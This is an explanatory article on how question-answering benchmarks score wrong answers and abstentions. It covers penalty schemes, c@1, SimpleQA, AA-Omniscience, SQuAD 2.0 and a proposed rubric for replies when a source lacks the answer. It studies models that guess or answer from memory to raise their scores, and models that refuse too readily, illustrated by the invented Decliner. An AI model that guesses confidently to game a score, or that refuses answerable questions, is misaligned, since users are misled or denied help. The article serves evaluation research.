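With a penalty of k points per wrong answer, the Guesser scores 75 − 25k and the Reporter 72 − 8k. The scores are equal when k is 3/17, or about 0.18, and the Reporter leads at any higher penalty. The two models differ only on the 20 questions where the text is silent, where the Guesser gains 3 points for its matches and loses 17k for its misses. At a penalty of 3/17, guessing and abstaining have the same expected score when a model has a 15% chance of being right, and the Guesser matched the key on 15% of those 20 questions.

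A small penalty is therefore enough to put the Reporter first. But if the penalty k exceeds 7.75, the Picker beats the Reporter, even though the Picker leaves 90 questions unanswered, including 70 whose answers are in the text.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Kalai and colleagues trace error penalties to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that recognize printed characters. Such a machine can reject a smudged letter and leave it for a person to read. Under Chow's rule, the machine names its most probable letter only if that probability reaches a fixed threshold. Chow proved that no other rule makes fewer errors for the same share of rejected letters. The threshold depends on how heavily errors are penalized relative to rejections. If a correct answer scores 1, a rejection 0 and an error −k, the threshold is k ÷ (k + 1).

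Exams for people have used penalties too. Until 2016, the SAT, an American college admissions test, took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question. A blind guess was worth 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0 points on average, and a student who could rule out one option gained slightly by guessing. Answering therefore raised the expected score whenever a student was more than 20% confident, a threshold far below what most people would want from a model reading a contract for them.

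Peñas and Rodrigo (2011) took another approach with c@1, a score for question-answering systems that may leave questions blank. It has no explicit penalty. Instead, each unanswered question earns partial credit equal to the system's overall accuracy:

c@1 = (right + unanswered × right ÷ total) ÷ total

The Reporter's accuracy is 0.72, so its 20 abstentions earn 0.72 each, and its c@1 is (72 + 14.4) ÷ 100, or 0.864. The Guesser has no abstentions and stays at 0.75. A system that never answers has an accuracy of 0, so its abstentions earn nothing.

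The drawback is that the threshold for answering depends on how good the system is. One more answer raises the Reporter's c@1 only if its chance of being right is more than about 60%. A weaker system that gets 20 questions right and 30 wrong and leaves 50 blank would gain from any guess with more than a 13% chance of being right. A false answer harms the user just as much when it comes from a weak system, so it makes little sense to reward weak systems for riskier guesses.

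### SimpleQA and CRAG

SimpleQA, the closed-book test that OpenAI released in 2024, doesn't subtract points, but a judge model sorts replies into three groups: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its makers proposed combining accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted questions in an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two:

F = 2 × right ÷ (answered + total)

Answering one more question raises this F-score if the answer's chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. F can't exceed 1, so a model that is more than 50% sure always gains by answering. Kalai and colleagues point out that people often report plain accuracy for SimpleQA instead, which its makers did not intend.

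The choice of score changes which of the two small models ranks higher. In the *Nature* run without special instructions, o4-mini leads on accuracy, 20.6% to 16.0%, but GPT-5-mini leads on F-score, 0.23 to 0.21. If each wrong answer subtracts one point, GPT-5-mini scores about −5 out of 100 and o4-mini about −56, so both do worse than a program that always abstains, which would score 0.

In CRAG, the collection of questions with web pages that Wei and colleagues used for training, human graders give 1 for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one with minor flaws, 0 for a missing one and −1 for an incorrect one. The automatic version gives 1 for both perfect and acceptable answers. The penalty for incorrect answers can reverse a ranking. In the CRAG runs by Wei and colleagues, Llama got more answers right after training with an answer-only reward than with a three-level reward (60.3% against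 56.6%), but its CRAG score would be much lower (20.8 against 37.2).

The table applies each score to the invented test. The last column gives the threshold that one more answer's chance of being right must exceed to raise the Reporter's score.

| Score | Guesser | Reporter | Picker | Threshold for the Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 40% |
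| CRAG's automatic score | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 50% |
| c@1 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 60% |

Every score except accuracy puts the Reporter first, and none of them puts the Picker close to the other two.

### The AA-Omniscience index

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a closed-book test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, so the score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, and it ranges from −100 to 100. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

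The current version, 1.1, dates from October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions. The company dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had already published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The questions are harder than in the first version, so most models score lower and results from the two versions can't be compared directly.

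At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its score was 22 points lower than its accuracy, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 10%.

The page also gives a hallucination rate, which is the share of a model's failures that were wrong answers:

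hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partial + not attempted)

Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 11% and score of 54 imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 got more questions right, whether through knowledge or guessing, but made more than four times as many errors. On these figures, Fable 5.1 would lead if each wrong answer lost less than about 0.5 points, and Gemini 4 Carbon would lead if the penalty were higher.

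A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee a high score. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but did not reach the top three, so its accuracy can't have been much above 48%. A model can also raise its score while hallucinating more. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 gained 7 points over Opus 4.8 on the first version of the test, even though it answered more often when unsure and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Claude Fable 5's record in June 2026 to high accuracy rather than few hallucinations. By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without a loss of accuracy.

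Artificial Analysis's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, doesn't use the penalized score. Instead, accuracy on the test counts for 10% of the index and the hallucination rate for 5%. This still discourages wrong answers, but it can fail to reward a correct one. Suppose Fable 5.1 correctly answered one more question in every 100 instead of declining it. Its accuracy would rise by one point, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from about 69% to 71%, because the same 22 wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The higher hallucination rate would cancel roughly all of the gain from accuracy, whereas the penalized score would rise by one point.

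Models take this test without documents or search. A high score shows that a model declines to answer when its memory fails. The same model may decline less readily when it has a relevant-looking page that lacks the answer.

### Telling the model how it will be scored

Most of these tests don't include the scoring rule in the prompt. A model that doesn't know the penalty can't adjust to it, so a low score may reflect a poor guess about the rules. Kalai and colleagues propose an *open rubric*, which states in the question how the test scores wrong answers and abstentions. For example, the question might end with a note that correct answers earn 1 point and incorrect ones lose 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right.

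For their experiment, they stated the rule in an equivalent form, in which a right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0, and abstaining a fraction t. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives the usual form, with a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t), so 75% credit for abstaining is equivalent to a penalty of 3. They chose this form because it is easier to understand, and a small trial with penalties gave similar results.

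The experiment tested whether a developer who looks at the scores would adopt a method that reduces false answers. The method was the consistency check described earlier, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The researchers ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without the check. They first asked the questions as written, then repeated them with the scoring stated, using rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer.

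Each cell below gives the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Scoring not stated, k = 0 (accuracy) | Scoring not stated, k = 1 | Scoring stated, k = 0 | Scoring stated, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
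| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the scoring wasn't stated, the check lowered every model's accuracy, by 10 points for Gemini 3 Pro. But it also cut Gemini's wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9%, as the difference between the first two columns shows. When the scoring was stated, the check improved the score of every model at every penalty, including 0.

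In the second column, where the penalty was 1 but the models weren't told about it, all four scored higher with the check. The penalty was enough to make the honest method look better, even without stating the rule. Stating it mainly helped the models without the check, which then abstained more on their own. Grok 4's score without the check rose from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as it gained from the check under unstated scoring.

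The result at a stated penalty of 0 also depends on a change in the method. A model told to make its best guess shouldn't abstain, so the researchers had it compare its two answers and pick the better one, which produced the gain of 1 or 2 points. A developer who builds a consistency check therefore doesn't have to lose accuracy when a test demands an answer, provided the system can switch between abstaining and choosing an answer.

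Kalai and colleagues didn't design the experiment to rank the four models, which ran on default settings at different costs. The models also had no source to consult.

### When models ignore the penalty

Open rubrics work only if models respond to them. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 leading models on math word problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They told the models the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximize their expected score. With penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 50%, 83%, 96% and 99% confident, respectively.

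The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty hardly changed either figure. A model that answers everything and gets 90% right averages 0.4 points per question at a penalty of 5 but −9.1 at a penalty of 100, where never answering would score 0. Models trained for long reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, did no better and were sometimes among the least responsive to the penalty.

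Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that instructions can't override training that rewards any answer over none. The *Nature* experiment doesn't fully support this, because its four models did abstain more as the stated stakes rose. Several differences between the tests could explain the conflicting results. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, and a model may detect a missing fact more easily than an error in a calculation that seems sound. A math problem also contains everything needed to solve it, so there is no missing fact to detect. Some of the *Nature* models were also newer, and their prompts offered credit for abstaining rather than taking away points for errors, though the small trial with penalties suggests that the wording mattered little.

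Models in both studies reacted too weakly to the penalties, since the *Nature* models without the check also scored below 0 at penalties of 3 and 9.

Training may help only partly. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.5 4B on math problems with varying stated penalties. It abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but the effect was weak. It also did not match copies that were each trained with a single fixed penalty.

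Neither study gave models a document that might lack the answer. A useful follow-up would state the same penalties but ask questions that the supplied document doesn't answer. If a model abstains on those questions but not on math problems, its failure to abstain on math comes mostly from overconfidence in its own reasoning. If it answers both kinds of question, the habit of answering is the more likely cause.

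### Choosing the size of the penalty

The right penalty depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person asking. Someone settling a bet about the bridge is harmed little by a wrong name. A town about to engrave the name on a plaque might consider a wrong name 50 times as bad as a right one is good, which calls for 98% confidence, so no single k suits both. Even a small penalty may be too much for some tasks. Artificial Analysis distinguishes factual questions from work such as coding a new feature, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful.

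OpenAI's guidelines for its models don't determine how large the penalty should be either. They rank right answers above abstentions and abstentions above wrong answers, and any penalty above 0 fits that ranking.

The size of the penalty can decide which model scores highest. In the 2026 comparison of RAG products by Do Rosario and colleagues, the Gemini product fell from second place to last when the penalty rose from 4 to 9. Mohamadi and colleagues saw the same effect when they scored their logic-puzzle models under several penalties. The copy trained without a penalty averaged 0.837 when wrong answers lost no points and −2.36 when each lost 20. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.559 when each wrong answer lost 20 points.

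A benchmark can avoid choosing a single penalty k by publishing the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Readers can then multiply the percentage of wrong answers by their own k and subtract the result from the percentage of right answers. This works when the model isn't told how it will be scored. If it is told, it may behave differently at each penalty, so the testers have to run it again for each one.

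Outside a test, people almost never state a penalty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that unstated scoring has the advantage of being closer to how people use models. A model that abstains perfectly when told that each error loses 3 points might still guess when a clerk asks who designed the bridge. A company could state a penalty in its standing instructions to the model, but it would have to choose one value for all its users, and the instruction might have little effect on current models.

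Large penalties also magnify grading mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects a share e of right answers, a model should answer only when:

p > k ÷ ((k + 1) × (1 − e))

With a penalty of 9 and a judge that wrongly rejects 10% of right answers, the confidence threshold for answering reaches 100%, so even a model that is certain of its answer gains nothing by giving it. In the 2024 experiment on hedged replies, GPT-4o, as the judge, rejected 7.3% of plainly worded right answers, which would raise the threshold at a penalty of 9 from 90% to 97%. It rejected 26.3% of right answers when they were hedged, so no hedged answer would be worth giving at that penalty. A test with a heavy penalty therefore needs a much more accurate judge than a test that measures only accuracy.

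### The same zero for every abstention

Penalties lower the score for a wrong answer but leave every abstention at 0, whatever the source contains. Correctly reporting that a record doesn't include the designer's name earns the same 0 as refusing to give the name when the record includes it.

Suppose a fourth model takes the test of 100 questions. It refuses to answer 20 questions that the text answers, and it answers from memory all 20 questions on which the text is silent, matching the key on 12 of them. That 60% rate is realistic, since GPT-4o answered 61.4% of the Musique questions correctly when the text was insufficient.

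| | Text has the answer: right | Text has the answer: wrong | Text has the answer: refused | Text is silent: matches key | Text is silent: misses key | Text is silent: report of silence | Score at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | 72 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 64 |
| Fourth model | 60 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 64 |

The Reporter and the fourth model each have 72 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 20 abstentions, so they tie at every penalty. They also tie on c@1 and SimpleQA's F-score. Yet the Reporter reported every gap in the source, while the fourth model abstained only when the source contained the answer. A developer would need to fix quite different things in the two models but couldn't learn that from the score.

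A penalty also doesn't discourage a confident model from answering from memory. If a model is 95% sure from its training that Ruth Calloway designed the bridge, naming her earns an average of 0.9 points with a penalty of 1, even if the user told it to rely only on the record. The penalty would have to exceed 19 before the model scored better by saying that the record doesn't name the designer. Do Rosario and colleagues addressed this by counting any answer as wrong when the pages didn't contain one. The products still earned nothing for declining those questions, just as they earned nothing for declining questions the pages did answer.

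This also limits how high an honest model can score. A model that read every text perfectly and reported every gap would get 80 points out of 100 on the invented test, whatever the penalty for wrong answers. It could score higher only by answering questions that the text does not cover.

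## Tests in which "the source does not say" is the correct answer

Penalizing wrong answers still gives zero points for correctly saying that the source is silent, but a different answer key can give credit for it. On the invented test, the key could list "The source does not say" as the correct answer to the 20 questions the source doesn't answer. That response would then earn a full point, and any name would earn zero, even if it were true.

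The table shows how three of the earlier models score under this key, along with a new one, the Decliner, which replies "The source does not say" to every question.

| Model | Text has the answer: right (of 80) | Text is silent: reported (of 20) | Accuracy, old key | Accuracy, new key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | 72 | 20 | 72% | 92% |
| Guesser | 72 | 0 | 75% | 72% |
| Fourth model | 60 | 0 | 72% | 60% |
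| Decliner | 0 | 20 | 0% | 20% |

The Guesser loses the 3 points it got for matching names, while the Reporter gains 20. The Reporter and the fourth model had tied at every penalty but now finish 32 points apart. A test with this key can still subtract points for wrong answers, but an accurate report is now worthwhile even without a penalty.

### From NIL to SQuAD 2.0

This kind of answer key is older than today's language models. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a yearly comparison of search systems called the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). In its question-answering contest, systems searched a large document collection for a short snippet that answered a question. According to NIST's *Proceedings* (2001), the organizers stopped guaranteeing that year that the collection contained an answer. A system could return "NIL" if it found none.

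NIL was the correct response to 49 of the questions, according to NIST's *Main Task* (2002). Systems needed a rule for when to answer NIL. QUANTUM, from the University of Montreal, scored its candidate answers and looked for a large drop between scores.

Reading tests were slower to adopt the idea. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) notes that datasets before 2018 contained some unanswerable questions, but mostly by mistake. The makers of two of them, TriviaQA and NewsQA, found texts that lacked the answer and left those cases out of the finished tests.

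In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) created SQuAD 2.0 by adding 53,775 unanswerable questions to the original SQuAD. They paid online workers to write up to five questions for each paragraph that it could not answer. Each question had to refer to something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. The workers also saw the original SQuAD questions, which encouraged them to write in the same style.

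One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph doesn't give. A careless reader might answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act". For both people and machines, about half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions were the plausible answer that the worker had in mind.

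A system abstains on SQuAD 2.0 by leaving its answer blank. If the question is unanswerable, a blank scores 1 on both exact match and token F1, and any other answer scores 0. This rule suited the systems of 2018, which copied their answers from the paragraph. A current model that writes "The paragraph doesn't name the treaty" would score 0 unless another program first converted its sentence into a blank.

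Always leaving the answer blank earns 48.9 out of 100 on the test set, because 4,332 of its 8,862 questions are unanswerable. The best system in 2018 scored 66.3, closer to that baseline than to the human score of 89.5. It abstained when its estimated probability that a question was unanswerable exceeded a threshold, which the researchers chose to maximize F1 on a separate set of questions. In 2019, other researchers reached 83 by training a model on additional unanswerable questions written by a program.

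SQuAD 2.0 is only partly a test of noticing missing facts. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 100 of the unanswerable questions and found that 24 asked for something the paragraph left out, as the bridge question does. Another 69 changed a detail, such as a name, a date or a "not", so that the paragraph no longer answered the question. The remaining 7 were actually answerable.

### Blanket refusal

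The Decliner gets 20% on the invented test and would get 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0, though it is equally useless on both. Its score depends only on the proportion of questions that are unanswerable. A test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions limits a system that always answers or always declines to about 50%.

But one average still can't show which mistakes a model makes. Two error rates can:

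- *missed silence*: the share of silent sources for which the model gives an answer anyway
- *over-refusal*: the share of sources containing the answer for which the model declines

| Model | Missed silence | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | 0% | 0% |
| Guesser | 100% | 0% |
| Fourth model | 100% | 25% |
| Picker | 0% | 88% |
| Decliner | 0% | 100% |

These rates don't depend on how many silent sources the test contains, so a company can apply them to its own mix of questions. Suppose one model correctly answers 90% of answerable questions and recognizes that the source is silent on 50% of the rest. A more cautious model gets 80% of the answerable questions and 90% of the rest right. On a test split evenly between the two kinds of question, the cautious model scores 85% and the other 70%. In a product where only 2% of questions lack an answer, the cautious model scores 80% and the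 other 89%.

Averaging the two rates can bring the problem back. The Guesser is right on 90% of answerable questions and 0% of those where the source is silent, so it averages 45%. The Decliner averages 50% and ranks higher. Multiplying the rates avoids this, since it gives the Guesser and the Decliner zero and the Reporter 90%.

### Clues in the question

A model can also score well without reading the source if unanswerable questions have a recognizable style. For example, workers might use "never" more often when writing questions that the paragraph doesn't answer. A model could then learn to abstain whenever a question contains that word.

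Rajpurkar and colleagues found the task easier when a program created the unanswerable questions. In one version, the program paired a question with a different paragraph from the same article. In another, it swapped names and numbers or replaced words with their opposites. The best system scored 83.0 on the first version and 89.6 on the second, compared with 67.6 on the equivalent set with questions written by people.

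Rosenthal and colleagues used openings such as "what" and "where" in similar proportions for answerable and unanswerable questions, so the first word is less useful as a clue to whether a question can be answered. But each unanswerable question is paired with a random passage, which may not contain a plausible wrong answer. A model might recognize some of these questions as unanswerable because the passage is about another part of the subject.

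Peng and colleagues used a language model to write questions closer to the source. They started with 2,000 news articles from 2024, most of them too recent for the tested models to have seen in training. The method works like this:

1. The model lists the main claims in an article.
2. The researchers hide a third of the claims, and the model guesses what they were. They repeat this for the other claims, over several rounds, so the list gradually drifts away from the article.
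3. The model removes every claim that the article supports.
4. It turns each remaining claim into a question.
5. It discards any question that the article answers.

The resulting questions resemble their articles. When the researchers used each question as a search query, the article it came from was the top result about half the time. The answerable and unanswerable questions both average 16 words.

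However, the instructions for writing answerable and unanswerable questions differ in a way that could leave a clue. Unanswerable questions must be "intentionally confusing", and answerable ones must be free of confusion. The model also must not mention people or places from outside the article in answerable questions, while the final check on unanswerable questions is for such mentions. A program that only searched for names that don't appear in the article might therefore do better than chance.

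Test makers can look for clues like these by training a simple classifier on the questions alone. If it can predict which questions are unanswerable, their wording contains such clues.

### Two sources for the same question

The most reliable way to remove clues from the question is to ask it with two versions of the source that differ only in whether the fact is present. Kamiński and colleagues did this with MuSiQue when they looked for signals inside models, and a classifier that used only the words did no better than guessing.

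For the bridge, one version of the record could include the sentence "Ruth Calloway designed the bridge in 1929." The other could have "Thomas Hale inspected the bridge in 1932" in its place. Replacing the sentence keeps the two records about the same length and leaves a plausible wrong name in the silent one. The pair of replies then reveals more than either reply alone:

| Reply when the record names Calloway | Reply when it doesn't | Likely explanation |
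|---|---|---|
| Ruth Calloway | Report of silence | The model read both records correctly |
| Ruth Calloway | Ruth Calloway | It answered from memory at least once |
| Ruth Calloway | Thomas Hale | It chose the most likely name in the text |
| Report of silence | Report of silence | It declines too readily or missed the name |

A grader can choose to give a point only when both replies in a pair are right. The Decliner and a model that always gives a name would then each score 0% instead of 50%. A model that recognizes half the time that the source is silent, and makes no other mistakes, would score 50% on pairs but 75% on single questions.

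Pairs don't fully show whether a model is reading or remembering, because a model that already knows Calloway's name could give it without finding it in the first record. The tester can check for this by replacing her with an invented designer in that record. If the model still answers "Ruth Calloway", it isn't using the record.

### Checking that a source is really silent

A checker can confirm that a source contains a fact by finding one sentence, but confirming that the fact is missing means reading everything, which is impractical for a large collection. So NIST describes its 49 NIL questions as having "no known correct answer" in the documents. While developing the contest, its assessors searched for an answer to each question and left a blank if they found none. The competing systems later found correct answers in the collection to some of these questions, so NIL was no longer the right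 response to them.

Test makers can still use this method by reviewing the answers that models give to supposedly unanswerable questions. Agreement among models isn't enough to show that the source contains the answer, because several models may have learned the same fact in training. A quotation from the source is better evidence, because a person can look it up and decide whether it answers the question.

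When the source is a single paragraph, several people can read all of it. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected an average of 4.8 human answers to each question in their development and test sets to measure human performance. Even so, 7 of the 100 questions they examined that were labeled unanswerable had answers. If that rate holds for the test set, the grading rewards a false report of silence and marks the correct answer wrong on about 3.4% of all its questions.

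Rosenthal and colleagues took their unanswerable questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches paired with Wikipedia pages. Five people agreed that each of the 600 questions in the development and test sets had no answer. The other 1,791, which were used for training, each rely on one person's judgment.

When a language model writes the questions, people usually check only a sample. Peng and colleagues had two people label each of 216 questions and asked two more to settle disagreements. The original labels were right for 94.91% of the sample, so 11 were wrong. The other 19,000 or so questions have only automatic labels.

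Searching the text for the answer isn't enough to show that a source is silent, because several sentences together may imply a fact that none of them states. In the study by Joren and colleagues, searching for the key answer was a less accurate check than having a model work through the question step by step.

Removing a known fact from a source makes it easier to check that the source is silent, because the tester only has to make sure that no other sentence repeats or implies that fact. This works well for a one-page record but less well for a company archive, where the same name may appear in an invoice, a letter and a photo caption.

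### Grading what the report says

Written reports that a source is silent are harder to grade than blank answers, which are either right or wrong. A report can be vague, specific or partly false, so some recent tests use a judge model to decide which ones count as correct.

In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on requests based on real queries to company RAG systems in China. In 227 cases, the documents were on the right subject but lacked the information needed. Experts checked that it was missing. Only 12 of these gaps occurred naturally, and the researchers constructed the rest.

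The judge gives each reply 1 if it is a valid refusal and 0 if it isn't. Any statement that the model can't answer counts as a valid refusal, whether or not it explains that the documents lack the answer or that the question goes beyond them. "I do not know" therefore scores the same as a precise account of what is missing. Guesses and answers from memory score 0. In one example, the text mentions only that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, France, and the model replies that Paris is the capital of France. The reply is true but scores 0 because the text doesn't establish it.

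Claude Opus 4.5 did best, refusing correctly in 42.7% of cases, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct did worst, at 6.6%. These are 2025 models. The requests were much more complicated than the bridge question, averaging about eight instructions each on things like format, tone and length.

All 227 cases lacked the answer, so a model that refused everything would score 100% on this measure. It would do badly on another part of the test, which measures how much of the documents' relevant information a reply includes.

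Miao and colleagues also compared requests that had explicit rules for handling evidence with requests that had none. Only 2 of the 13 models showed a significant difference in how often they refused correctly. But those rules also cover citations and contradictory sources, so the rules in many requests may not have mentioned missing information.

Some requests specify what a report should contain. A user might ask for revenue by region and tell the model to write "Data Unavailable" where a figure is missing. A separate score for following instructions then depends on whether the model does so. This score grades the report's content only when the user has specified it.

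Peng and colleagues are stricter about replies that mix an answer with an admission. Their judge fails any reply that attempts an answer at any point, even if it later acknowledges that the article doesn't contain one. For example, "Ruth Calloway designed it, though the record doesn't mention her" would fail. The judge agreed with people on 110 of 113 replies when its instructions included worked examples, and on 99 when they didn't.

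In *SOOHAK*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked mathematicians to write new problems. They rejected some problems for containing contradictions, lacking an assumption or having no unique answer, and turned 99 of these into a test. A model passes by giving a *diagnostic refusal*, which points out that the problem has no definite answer as written. It fails if it answers as though the problem were sound, or if it only says "I can't solve this" without discussing whether the problem makes sense.

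The best model, GLM-5, passed 49.49% of the time. More reasoning didn't reliably help. With a higher reasoning setting, GPT-OSS-120B solved 26.5% of the hardest ordinary problems in at least one of three tries, up from 18.5%, but its success rate on the flawed problems fell from 60.6% to 52.5%.

Diagnostic refusals should "ideally" include a brief explanation, but the rules don't require one. Requiring a reason, as *RefusalBench* does with its codes, makes it harder for a model to pass by refusing at random, but a model that correctly declines can still fail by giving the wrong flaw.

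Son and colleagues average the scores on two sets of sound problems and the set of flawed ones, so that the result counts both refusals and ordinary problem solving. This moves GPT-5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, which is slightly better at the sound problems. A model that called every problem flawed would average 33%, so the separate scores are still needed.

None of these tests gives extra credit for offering the most closely related fact in the source, though this could be useful to the person asking. One SQuAD 2.0 question asks how much sea-level rise a climate panel's fourth report projected. The paragraph gives only the third report's projection, 9 to 88 cm. A model could reply, "The paragraph doesn't give the fourth report's projection, but the third report's was 9 to 88 cm." A good rubric would give such a reply full marks if it makes clear that the figure comes from a different report,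 but SQuAD 2.0 would give it zero because it isn't blank.

### A rubric for the bridge replies

The proposed rubric below grades replies when the user has asked the model to rely on a source that does not contain the answer. The judge needs the question, the source, the true answer if known, and a human checker's note on what the source is missing.

| Rank | Reply | Points | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
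| 1 | "The record has the bridge's opening year and cost, but it doesn't name a designer." | 10 | Identifies what the source lacks and makes no false claim about it |
| 2 | "I don't know." | 5 | Declines without mentioning the source |
| 3 | "It was probably the county engineer." | 2 | Gives an unsupported answer, worded as a guess |
| 4 | "Ruth Calloway designed it." | 1 | States an unsupported answer as fact, and it is true |
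| 5 | "Thomas Hale designed it." | 0 | States an unsupported answer as fact, and it is false |

"The source does not say" is the best answer because it is true, the user can check it, and the user learns to look elsewhere. "I don't know" doesn't mislead the user, but it is less informative.

The county engineer reply ranks third because "probably" marks it as a guess. It ranks below "I don't know" because nothing in the record supports the guess, and the user may still act on it.

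Ranking the Ruth Calloway reply fourth is the most debatable choice, since hers is the only correct name. But the user asked for an answer from the record and can't tell that this name came from somewhere else. The reply's single point separates it from the Thomas Hale reply, which is just as unsupported and also false. If the user had allowed general knowledge, the Calloway reply should score much higher, and a reply that said the record is silent, then gave her name and labeled it as outside knowledge, should get all 10 points.

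When the record does name Calloway, the correct name should earn 10 points. A wrong name, "I don't know" and a false report of silence should each earn 0. A model can then do well only by telling the two kinds of record apart. Suppose it is certain of Calloway's name from training but unsure whether the record includes it. If q is the probability that the record is silent, reporting silence earns 10q points on average, and naming her earns 10(1 − q) + q. Reporting silence scores higher on average when q is above about 53%.

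This rubric also has a weakness, because a model can name the missing fact by copying it from the question. It can write "The record doesn't name the bridge's designer" without understanding the record. Questions with several parts make copying less useful. If the user asks who designed the bridge and what it cost, the full-credit reply is "It cost $48,000, but the record doesn't name the designer." The Decliner would fail the part about cost, the Guesser would fail the part about the designer, and a model that reported the wrong gap would fail both.
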